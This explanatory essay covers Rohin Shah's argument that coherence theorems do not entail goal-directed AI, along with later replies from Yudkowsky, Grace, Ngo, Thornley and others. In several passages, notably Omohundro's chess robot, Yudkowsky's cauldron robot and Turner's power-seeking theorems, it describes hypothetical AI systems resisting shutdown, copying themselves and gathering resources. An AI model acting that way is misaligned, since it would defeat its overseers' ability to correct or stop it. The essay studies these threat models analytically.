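# Rohin Shah's argument that coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed AI

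## The claim that a superintelligent AI must maximise expected utility

Coherence arguments come from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. They conclude that an agent whose choices do not fit the pattern of maximising expected utility will follow a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available to it. Since about 2008, several writers on AI risk have used such arguments to predict how a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at nearly every task, would behave. In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the arguments give no reason to expect such a system to pursue goals.

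Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* appeared on 3 December 2018 in the second part of *Value Learning*, a sequence of online essays on whether people could make an AI safe by giving it the correct utility function. The first part was about how hard that would be, and the second was about the more basic question of why anyone should think about AI in terms of utility functions.

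### Utility and the four axioms

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every number or adding a million to each changes none of the agent's choices.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the writers Shah was answering, gives an example in his tutorial *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose an apple is worth 1 unit to you, an orange 2 units and a plum half a unit. In exchange for one apple, a stranger offers to toss a coin and give you one orange for heads or three plums for tails. The expected utility of the offer is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities, which here is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75. An expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices we can describe as picking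 the option with the highest expected utility. It would take the bet, because keeping the apple is worth only 1.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences have this form. They considered an agent choosing between gambles, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and they laid down four conditions, now known as the VNM axioms:

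1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. This rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability, however small, could offset them.
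4. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A (and otherwise C) to the same chance of B (and otherwise C), whatever C may be.

By the VNM theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms has a utility function and always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function summarises the agent's preferences and need not exist anywhere in the agent's head. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, an observer can find a price per life, say $500,000, that fits everything he bought and everything he turned down, apart from complications at the edge of the budget. The administrator may find the idea of such a price repugnant and never think of one.

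### The penny for each trade

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that breaks them will accept trades that leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It then has an apple again but is three cents poorer, and nothing in its preferences will stop it from repeating the cycle.

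Decision theorists call a strategy dominated when another available strategy never does worse and does better in at least one case. Refusing all three trades dominates going round the circle. The example assumes that the agent cares about money, or about something that money buys, as Yudkowsky states. It doesn't determine which fruit the agent should like best, because any of the six ways to rank three fruits without ties would end the losses.

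A breach of independence is harder to spot. Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais paradox, a well-known finding about how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If u is utility and u($0) = 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

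Yudkowsky then shows how this inconsistency can lose you money. A coin toss decides whether you get nothing or go on to play, and a switch determines whether you play for a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts on the certain million. Before the toss, you are in effect choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If you win the toss, the choice is between the certain million and the 90% chance, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. If you had left the switch alone, you would have been a penny better off after losing the toss and two pennies better off after winning it.

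Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles for which Yudkowsky wrote extensively, gives the general pattern: an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some specified way, or else the agent incurs some specified penalty. Yudkowsky is candid that his fruit and coin examples are not proofs. For the real mathematics he points to results such as the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, on which any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian reasoning from some starting probabilities or is strictly worse than a rule that does. (The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem has the content that the argument about AI needs.)

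### From coherence to a single point of control

In the essay that closed his sequence in February 2019, Shah set out the case he was answering in four steps:

1. People should not be able to exploit an agent much more intelligent than they are. If they could find a flaw to exploit, the agent could find it too, and repair it.
2. Anything that nobody can exploit must be an expected utility maximiser. A superintelligent AI must therefore look like one to us.
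3. Even a slightly wrong utility function can lead to catastrophe when an agent maximises it.
4. Human values are complex and fragile, so it is difficult to get the utility function right.

If this claim is correct, mathematics determines every feature of a superintelligent AI except its utility function, so designers can make the system safe only by influencing that function. This explains the interest in what Shah calls ambitious value learning, the attempt to give an AI a utility function good enough that maximising it would be safe.

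The third step rests on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises hard for it. Yudkowsky's standard illustration is a robot that has to fill a cauldron. Its utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The function leaves out other things the people in the workshop care about, such as whether the room floods and whether anyone dies. It also sets no stopping point, because the robot can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full and so always has some reason to pour more water. The robot also has a reason to build other robots to carry on the job in case somebody switches it off.

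The example fairly illustrates the third step, but Yudkowsky wrote the robot's concern with the cauldron into its utility function by hand. The argument needs the second step to establish a comparable concern in an AI about which we know only that it is very intelligent, and Shah attacked that step.

### What Yudkowsky and Omohundro claimed

Yudkowsky (2016), in *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford University on 5 May, presented the link between coherence and utility as the starting point of the field. In MIRI's abridged transcript, *AI Alignment*, he discusses circular preferences, the hospital budget and the Allais switch under the heading "Coherent decisions imply a utility function". He concluded that once agents are advanced enough to have lost most of their qualitatively self-defeating behaviour, they will behave as if they had consistent utility functions. He therefore discussed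 future AI in terms of utility functions rather than the learning method that might produce it.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives the fullest statement of the reasoning. In its example, an agent wastes $150 on taxis from Berkeley to San Francisco to San Jose and back to Berkeley. Yudkowsky argues that this waste could be removed without the AI studying decision theory and resolving to be rational. The AI might notice the waste and modify itself, its programmers might object to paying for the taxis, or a training process might reward the behaviour that saves the money. Any strong and general pressure towards better performance should remove such obvious losses.

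Yudkowsky hedged the claim in several places. No agent with finite computing power can be perfectly coherent, so he predicted instead that humans would be unable to identify in advance any large incoherence in an advanced AI. An incoherence might survive if it does the agent no harm. One might also survive in a system that is powerful because it runs fixed algorithms with a lot of computation, if its makers can stop it from improving itself. An unknown alternative to probability theory and decision theory might also be better than both. He advised against letting a safety plan depend on the AI becoming coherent unless the plan had other safeguards. He gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to matter for human survival would have undergone strong, general optimisation.

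The "must" in the four-step version is therefore stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. Shah later acknowledged that people disagree about whether these texts contain the claim he was attacking. He did not think the disagreement mattered much, because readers came away believing the claim.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a related argument some years earlier. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) lists tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless their makers counteracted them. Later writers call these convergent instrumental subgoals, meaning aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any long-term goal. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation he gave in Memphis in March 2008, also uses an example of circular preferences, in which an agent drives endlessly between Memphis,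 New York and Chicago. He argued that markets and evolution select against only those irrationalities that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas an AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for every possible vulnerability and remove it unless the drawbacks were too great. In the limit, it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory.

But Omohundro assumes goals from the start. Before he mentions utility, he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. The paper has a similar definition, which Shah quotes against the popular reading. Omohundro's example is a robot built to play chess, which will resist being unplugged because it can't play chess unplugged. He introduces expected utility for when the robot has to weigh several goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers. His conclusions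 about self-protection and resources follow from the robot's goal of playing, and he doesn't argue that an intelligent system must have goals.

### What Shah means by a goal

All this leaves the word "goal" undefined. Shah tried to clarify its meaning in the essay immediately before his main one, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, by comparing two programs that play every game of noughts and crosses identically. One uses the minimax algorithm. It reads the rules, works through the possible continuations assuming its opponent will reply as well as possible, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its moves in a table that lists one for every position.

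If we reverse the rules of tic-tac-toe, so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly. The program that looks up its moves in a table keeps making the moves that used to win, so any halfway competent opponent will beat it. Describing the minimax program as trying to win is natural, and it is useful because it lets us predict what the program will do in situations we haven't seen it face. So Shah calls an agent goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. People who fear that an AI will resist being switched off are making this kind of prediction.

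Shah acknowledged that the definition is informal. "Human well-being" should count as a goal, while "follow this particular table" and "choose actions that begin with the letter A" should not, but he had no theory that separated them. He rejected a tidier definition, on which behaviour is goal-directed if it maximises expected utility for some utility function, because every possible behaviour would qualify. Checking whether the agent contains a search procedure would not separate them either. Many humans pursue goals without having such a procedure written into their brains, and an agent could search through its possible actions for one that begins with A.

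One reader objected that somebody had to compute the table, and that this person was trying to win. Someone replied that the goal used to select a behaviour doesn't have to be long-term or inside the system that carries the behaviour out.

Shah also suspected that people talk about goals partly because they do not know how a system gets its results. "It is trying to win" may then be their only model of the system, and they apply it even to extreme situations, where they should be much less sure. For example, OpenAI Five, a program that plays a team video game, learned by playing against itself. Someone who knows this can predict more specifically that it will probably cope badly with tactics that never came up in those games.

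He set these ideas against what he called the Misspecified Goal argument. According to this argument, very intelligent AI systems will be able to make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will work against us. Shah could not find a good citation for the argument, but he often heard it in conversation and assumed that most people who shared MIRI's outlook held it. When asked about it in the comments, he wrote that "conditional on the AI having goals, I do agree" with it. Similarly, at the end of the sequence, he said he thought all the classic concerns would apply to an AI that reasoned internally by maximising the expectation of some simple utility function.

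## Shah's proof that any behaviour maximises some utility function

In the essay now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah proved that any agent's behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. This is true even of a robot that twitches because a random number generator controls its motors, though nobody would say the robot was trying to achieve anything. So even if a superintelligent AI must maximise expected utility, that fact alone doesn't rule out any behaviour.

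### A point for every step

The proof uses histories and policies. A history is the whole sequence of observations and actions up to a given time, and a policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes after each possible history. Given an agent's complete policy, Shah defines a utility function U over pairs of a history h and an action a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

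The agent collects this number at every step, and its utility for the whole run is the total.

Suppose the robot can twitch only left or right and runs for three steps. We can treat its random numbers as if someone had drawn one in advance for each history. Suppose the draws give left for the first step, right for the history "left", and right for the history "left, right". The robot then twitches left, right, right and scores 3. The other seven sequences of three twitches each depart from the policy at least once, so none scores more than 2. The policy still earns every point in an unpredictable world, because it has an action for whatever the robot observes.

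Another of Shah's examples is an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A". U is 1 for those actions and 0 for all others. If its options are "advance", "beep" and "stop", it advances, and over three steps it too scores the maximum of 3. If a stranger offers it trades that it can "accept" or "refuse", it will accept every one until it has no money left. But it is no worse off by its own standards, because its utility function doesn't depend on money. Shah thought it hardly made sense to say that such agents could be exploited, since it is hard to see them as having preferences in the ordinary sense.

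The method also works for things that aren't agents. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, pointed out that every object maximises the function that assigns 1 to what its behaviour actually causes and 0 to anything else it might have caused. One reader of Shah's essay named such functions after the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

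### A robot that pulls out its own battery

Shah did not claim to have invented the construction, and linked to an earlier paper that contains a version of it, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). That paper proposes to align an agent by learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training the agent to maximise it. To show that a good enough reward function exists, the paper defines H as the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends. If H isn't empty, one such function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. An agent that maximises this reward will behave as intended with probability 1. The proof doesn't show how to find H, but like Shah's, it relies on the idea that for any behaviour, some function makes that behaviour optimal.

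One of the paper's authors noticed a flaw in Shah's version. Suppose the robot's policy is to pull out its own battery at step one, which ends the run with a score of 1. A robot that twitches at step one instead, then follows the policy for the next two steps, scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The policy is therefore not optimal under the utility function that Shah built from it.

The repair is to give the agent 0 at every step after its first deviation. The robot that twitches instead of pulling out its battery now scores 0, against 1 for the policy. In the earlier three-step example the policy still scores 3, and a robot that deviates scores 0, 1 or 2 depending on when it first does so. Shah accepted the correction. He had been assuming that the run never ends, in which case he thought either version would work. (The totals would then be infinite unless later points counted for less.)

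### The fruit trades as a history

The construction also applies to the agent that pays a penny for each trade and ends up with the apple it started with. That agent looks irrational because we treat the apple at the end as the same outcome as the apple at the beginning. If outcomes are histories, the agent has four to choose from: it can keep the apple, stop after one trade, stop after two, or make all three. If it prefers histories with more trades, its preferences are transitive, and it pays three cents for the history it likes best. This preference is odd, but it violates none of the VNM axioms.

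Shah argued that the VNM theorem still has content, because most of its axioms concern gambles and the construction contains none that we could observe. We see the agent take one history when it could have had others, and we can always rank that history above the rest. The theorem is useful to someone who already has probabilities and consistent preferences and wants to know how to act on them.

In a later comment, Shah described the theorem as a way to compress a record of an agent's choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Recording which of each pair an agent would choose takes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 entries. If its choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten is enough. Once you allow gambles, there are infinitely many options, so you can't list every choice. But if the agent obeys the axioms, ten numbers are enough, one for each outcome, because you can work out its choice between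 any two gambles by comparing their probability-weighted averages.

The theorem places no restriction on the ten numbers. Someone who also assumes that more money is always better will reach stronger conclusions, but those conclusions depend on the added assumption. Shah thought that the danger from AI depends on how a system ranks particular outcomes, which the theorem does not restrict. He also asked readers to imagine a universe without chance, in which an AI could predict everything. The AI would not need probabilities, and the theorem would show only that its preferences were transitive. Shah expected readers to agree that the AI would still be dangerous there, in which case the VNM theorem can hardly explain the danger.

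Shah later found that the philosopher James Dreier had made nearly all of his technical points in *Rational preference* (1996). Dreier called distinguishing outcomes by their details "fine individuation" and saw that it threatens to make the axioms trivial. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y on one occasion, Y over Z on another, and Z over X on a third. Her preferences seem circular, but the Y she took came at a different time from the Y she turned down, and with a different alternative, so she may not regard them as the same thing. Dreier's solution was to ask her whether these differences mattered to her. If she says they didn't, her preferences are inconsistent, but nobody could establish this from her choices alone.

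### What follows about goals

Every agent maximises some utility function, but some agents, such as the twitching robot, have no goals. Shah concludes that you can't infer that an agent has goals just because you can describe it as maximising expected utility. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an article by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, accepts this inference for any definition of goal-directed behaviour that excludes some behaviour. Shah's informal definition is therefore good enough here. The inference doesn't establish how likely an advanced AI is to have goals.

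A reader worried that a twitching robot could be dangerous, because if it wanted to keep twitching, it might seize resources to protect itself against breaking down. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat. But a robot whose motor is driven by random numbers isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down on Tuesday, the utility function that fits its behaviour awards a point for breaking down on Tuesday. We derive that function from the robot's behaviour, and it plays no part in producing the behaviour.

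You might also object that the robot is stupid, whereas the argument concerns superintelligence. Shah replied that an agent could have an excellent model of the world, predict the effects of all its possible actions, and still twitch, because nothing connected the predictions to its choice of action. Such an agent seems intelligent, at least in principle, and defining intelligence to exclude it would make having goals part of the definition. Shah fully agreed that nobody would build such a thing, but that is a fact about what people want from machines and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

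The co-author who had corrected the construction also argued that an agent with a separate random entry for every history would need a table too large for the universe to hold. With two possible actions, there are about 10^90 histories of 300 steps, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. This is a good reason to set aside that version of the random agent, but, as Shah replied, a robot can twitch at random without using a table.

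The same distinction affects the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Shah considered functions that assign 1 to some histories and 0 to others. If such a function mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, it is slightly wrong, but the harm is minor. The frightening examples involve errors about a high-level concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Functions with such errors are a small, special group, and all of them would produce goal-directed behaviour. Shah therefore thought it clearer to warn about slightly wrong goals than about slightly wrong utility functions.

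Shah still expected an agent that works out its actions from an explicit utility function to have goals most of the time. A function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goals. The cauldron-filling robot is such an agent. The function that fits the random robot is at least as long as the list of the robot's twitches, and the robot never uses it to choose its actions.

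### Restricting outcomes to world-states

The construction requires utility to be a function of histories and actions, and several readers thought this missed the point of coherence arguments. One proposed that utility should depend only on the state of the world at a single time, with no record of the agent's actions included in that state. This rules out U(h, a), and an agent that pays to end up where it started has then wasted its money.

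Shah replied by asking why an AI should have preferences over world-states. He thought there were reasons to expect such preferences, for example that people will want agents that get results. But relying on any such reason adds an assumption to the theorem, and his essay was meant to show that the argument needs one. Another reader suggested allowing utility to depend on history, but only in restricted ways, and complained that Shah was attacking an argument nobody had intended. Shah agreed with the complaint. His point was that the intended argument rests on an intuition about what an AI will care about.

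Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, examined the restriction to world-states in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He concluded that Shah was broadly right, though the matter was more complicated than Shah's essay suggested. Ngo noted that the VNM axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, while Yudkowsky's prediction is about what an agent does over time. To connect the two, we have to decide what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are complete histories of the universe, no series of choices is incoherent. If they are world-states, an agent is coherent when we can give each state a fixed value such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total value from then on.

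The second option makes circular travel incoherent, but Ngo found that it also excludes sensible aims. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. In the final year, the world may contain no trace of whether anyone read it in year 400, so you can't tell from any snapshot whether you succeeded. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Many people also care morally about how things happen, not just how they end up.

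An agent also never returns to exactly the same world-state. A traveller who arrives back in San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. We normally ignore such differences, but no coherence theorem requires an agent to ignore them. To reach Yudkowsky's conclusion, we would have to sort outcomes by the features that people consider important, while leaving out those that take time to unfold. Ngo preferred to give up formal coherence as a predictor and use Shah's looser notion of goal-directedness, which is at least explicitly subjective. He later lost confidence that his two definitions were useful, but he stood by the post's overall argument.

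This seems to me the strongest support for Shah's reply, because it shows that moving from histories to world-states isn't enough. Shah also doubted that it was, and thought the states would have to be coarse, recording only what humans care about.

### Knowing what a system would have done

Another critic called Shah's slogan, that all behaviour can count as maximising expected utility, wildly misleading. The critic argued that in practice we often know what a system would do in other circumstances, and then describing it as a utility maximiser can fail, and that we also usually know which resources are scarce. The critic expected coherence theorems to yield predictions that experiments might refute, even about a bacterium swimming in search of food.

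Shah conceded that expected utility maximisation is not an empty description when we know this much. This is slightly puzzling, because a policy already includes the agent's response to every possible history. Presumably we also know how the agent would choose between the same outcomes, or gambles on them, in different situations. Such choices can conflict, as in the Allais paradox.

Shah denied that this rescued the argument about superintelligence, because that argument starts from knowing only that an AI is intelligent. He asked how anyone could infer from this what the AI would do in other circumstances. He agreed that for a particular system, it is often easy to supply the assumptions that give the theorems content. The critic accepted this answer but thought many readers had come away greatly underestimating how often coherence arguments have useful applications.

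### What Yudkowsky meant, and the change of title

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, agreed in a review that the VNM theorem doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever thought otherwise. Kosoy took him to mean that an agent which already has goals must maximise expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents. This may well be what he meant, and it resembles Omohundro's reasoning. But it assumes that the agent has goals, so it doesn't support the argument that intelligence alone makes an AI goal-directed. Kosoy also granted that this assumption implies little without further constraints, and concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions than the VNM axioms. Kosoy still thought agents with goals were worth studying, partly because people might need powerful ones to defend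 themselves against badly designed ones.

Daniel Filan, then a colleague of Shah's at Berkeley, wrote that the main claim was strictly true and that Shah had proved it in the first part of the essay. He was less happy with the title, because he considered the idea that you wouldn't agree to give away limitless money for nothing to be a coherence argument, and that idea does suggest some kind of goal. Shah answered that no theorem forbids giving the money away. You might do it because you think the other person would spend it better, or because you value their happiness. He suggested that "coherence theorems" might have been clearer.

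Filan also asked how likely a random utility maximiser is to be goal-directed. Shah called the probability "astronomically low" if the utility function assigns a random number to every possible sequence of states and actions, and the actions are as fine-grained as individual muscle movements. We can infer little from that estimate about the systems people will actually build, because, as Filan noted, the tasks people have in mind don't look like random utility functions.

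Shah changed "imply" to "entail" in his title after a discussion with Katja Grace. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace had taken him to be denying that coherence could strengthen goals that an agent already had in a weak form. A reader suggested the new word in the comments on her essay. Shah had been making a claim about logic, but in ordinary speech "imply" often means only "make more likely".

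## What must be added to get from coherence to goal-directed AI

AI companies train systems to get results, not to twitch at random. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a computer scores a system's behaviour and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, an agent trained to repair software might earn a point whenever the repaired program passes its tests. Shah's construction fits this agent as well as it fits the twitching robot, but it leaves out that the agent seems to be trying to make the tests pass. His critics have proposed several premises that would explain this and might also hold for a superintelligent AI.

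### Goals as the best prediction

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed a connection. He proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected utility maximiser.

He had two senses of "best" in mind. One is the prediction method that takes the least effort. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but it is quicker to ask what you would do if you wanted to win. The other is the shortest computer program that predicts the system's behaviour. For a robot that only twitches, the program can print "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and then maximised a utility function built to fit the robot's behaviour would be longer and predict no better. For the repair agent, "do whatever makes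 the tests pass" may well be shorter than a list of its responses to every possible bug.

Shah replied that this proves too much if meant as an argument for AI risk. Many people's best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. The reply works against the first sense, in which a laptop can count as an agent just because the observer doesn't understand it. It is weaker against the second, because the length of the shortest program doesn't depend on the observer (the choice of programming language changes it by at most a constant).

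The definition doesn't establish that an advanced AI will meet it. Fernandez thought most systems more intelligent than we are would meet it, but left the argument for another post. A reader pointed out that the definition is also hard to use in advance. To apply it to a proposed design, you would have to work out how the system behaves and compare that with how various maximisers behave. Once you knew how the system behaves, you could check directly whether it deceives anyone.

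### Counting reward functions

Another proposal is to ask what most goals have in common. Alexander Turner and four co-authors, including Shah, studied this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), using Markov decision processes. These are models of a world that moves from state to state, where the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

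Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and later choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states. In 18 of them, the highest reward is in one of the three states that the agent can reach only by staying on, so staying on is optimal for three-quarters of these reward functions. The theorems generalise this result to worlds with suitable symmetries, which include many where someone can shut the agent down. In these worlds, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

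"Most" here refers to the different ways of shuffling a reward function's numbers among the states, but designers don't choose a reward function by shuffling numbers at random. If they reward only the switched-off state, the optimal policy is to be switched off, no matter how many other reward functions would make staying on optimal. In addition, the theorems describe optimal policies, which training may not produce.

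The count also depends on attaching rewards to states rather than to whole sequences. The robot that twitches left or right for three steps has eight possible sequences, four beginning with each twitch. If we assign eight different utilities to these sequences in every possible order, each first twitch is best in half of the assignments. The preference for open options therefore disappears, and it returns only if some action ends the run early and so has fewer sequences after it. Turner's theorems support a claim about typical goals once we assume that the agent cares about states, but that assumption is part of what was in dispute.

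### Pressure towards consistency

Katja Grace objected in 2021 that Shah had put his whole argument in terms of logical implication. She argued that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviour more likely. She also argued that a coherent agent's behaviour has to fit the preferences and beliefs it really has, so it isn't enough that an observer can find a utility function that fits its actions.

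One of her examples is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership whose extra classes he can't attend. Nothing has gone wrong if we say that the program likes agreeing to offers. But if it really wants the user to have a gym, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently each time it compares two offers, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and a competitor without the fault has an advantage.

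Grace guessed that such changes would usually leave an agent's preferences close to where they started. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to end up wanting one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated, such as a ride on a dolphin. An agent that stops working against itself also pushes harder in whatever direction it was already going, as a company does when it stops replacing its chief executive and reversing its plans every few weeks. Grace concluded that becoming more coherent generally makes an agent more goal-directed.

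She offered this as a plausible hypothesis and didn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. She was also unsure whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent.

In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah said that the argument works if you assume that the agent cares about things and that those things are fairly simple. His objection was to the inference from "intelligent" to "cares about something". He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system (a program that answers questions in a specialist field) wouldn't care about anything, and he questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

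Grace then distinguished between weakly having goals, where outcomes sometimes affect an agent's decisions, and strongly having goals, where the agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. The pressure she described pushes agents from the first to the second. Shah agreed that this made sense, though he didn't know how large the effect was, and said the shaky step was the one from intelligence to weakly having goals. According to an AI Impacts summary that Shah approved, an AI that is already minimally goal-directed faces some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals.

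The repair agent probably meets that minimum, since its actions already depend on whether the tests will pass. Grace's argument therefore applies to it, but only because of how people trained it.

Grace's argument needs preferences that exist inside an agent and are distinct from its behaviour. She illustrated them with two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second to drive off eventually. Ngo objected that nobody can yet say what in an AI corresponds to the couples, and that when Grace tried to in a footnote, she went back to defining preferences by behaviour.

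Ngo compared expected utility to characters' health points in computer games. You could prove theorems about health points, and they are related to health, but a real person doesn't have a number of them. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a theorem showing doctors how to set priorities by assigning health points would be a great advance. Ngo accepted that it might help them decide whom to treat first, but thought it would mislead anyone trying to build an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and tissues. Similarly, he expected that people would need to understand an AI's concepts and desires to understand its goals. His objection doesn't refute the gym example, but it makes it harder to tell when a trained system is in the same position as Grace's assistant.

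### Agents that cannot rank everything

Grace and Shah both assumed that a coherent agent maximises expected utility. Thornley challenged this in *There are no coherence theorems* in February 2023. He targeted completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them.

You can also have what he calls a preferential gap. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, you would prefer the egg once someone added a dollar to it. If you still have no preference, you have a gap, and your preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar.

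In the standard argument against gaps, an agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and has a gap between the album and each of them. It first chooses between taking the egg with a dollar and moving on. If it moves on, it chooses between the album and the egg alone. Nothing in its preferences stops it from moving on and then taking the egg alone, a strategy dominated by taking the egg with a dollar at the start.

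Thornley answers that an agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule takes the album at the second choice. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it had no preference for the egg over the album. Thornley proved that following the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what it will be offered, and it can reason backwards from later choices. If everything available later were worse than something available now, such an agent would foresee this and wouldn't move on.

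He also went through the theorems that writers on AI usually cite. The VNM theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Wald's complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argued in 2022 that an agent can be exploited if it violates any of the VNM axioms, but his arguments for the three axioms other than completeness assume that preferences are complete. *Let's look for coherence theorems* later gave a precise version of the claim that only expected utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies, and proved it false in general.

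This is consistent with what Shah showed, that every agent maximises some utility function, because the two define outcomes differently. Thornley holds the outcomes fixed, so the egg counts as the same outcome whatever the agent turned down to get it. Shah's utility function can give the egg a different value after each history, so it fits Thornley's agent too.

Some readers objected to the title because they wanted to keep using "coherence theorem" for any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must be consistent in some way. Thornley replied that people could use the term as they liked, but that on any reading the theorems would either be false or fail to support the argument about AI. Another reader said he needed a more compelling case against completeness itself.

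John Wentworth and David Lorell raised a more serious objection, about planning under uncertainty, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). The same three options illustrate it. If a coin lands heads, the agent will get the album and may swap it for the egg with a dollar. If it lands tails, the agent will get the egg alone and may swap it for the album. The agent has no preference for either swap, so it may plan to keep whatever it gets, which gives it an even chance of the album or the egg alone. If it instead plans to swap in either case, it has an even chance of the album or the egg with a dollar. The second plan is better by the agent's own standards, because the chance of the album is the same and the egg comes with an extra dollar.

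Thornley's rule doesn't help here, because on tails the agent has never turned down the egg with a dollar. To avoid the worse plan, the agent must commit to both swaps, and it then behaves like an agent that ranks the album between the two versions of the egg. So an agent that plans ahead has some reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, which is the kind of pressure Grace described. This pressure depends on which choices the agent expects to face, and it doesn't refute Thornley's point about the theorems.

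### Training that grades outcomes

In a 2026 comment on *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Yudkowsky wrote that Shah's objection "seems to completely miss how the actual argument works". He argued that an agent could in theory prefer histories in which it trades fruit in a circle, but that almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will penalize circular strategies, so training would "crush out" such preferences. He thought natural selection had done the same to animals, which in daily life mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires.

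Suppose an early version of the repair agent tends to undo and redo each change several times before moving on. It runs out of time more often, passes fewer tests, and earns fewer points, so training weakens the habit.

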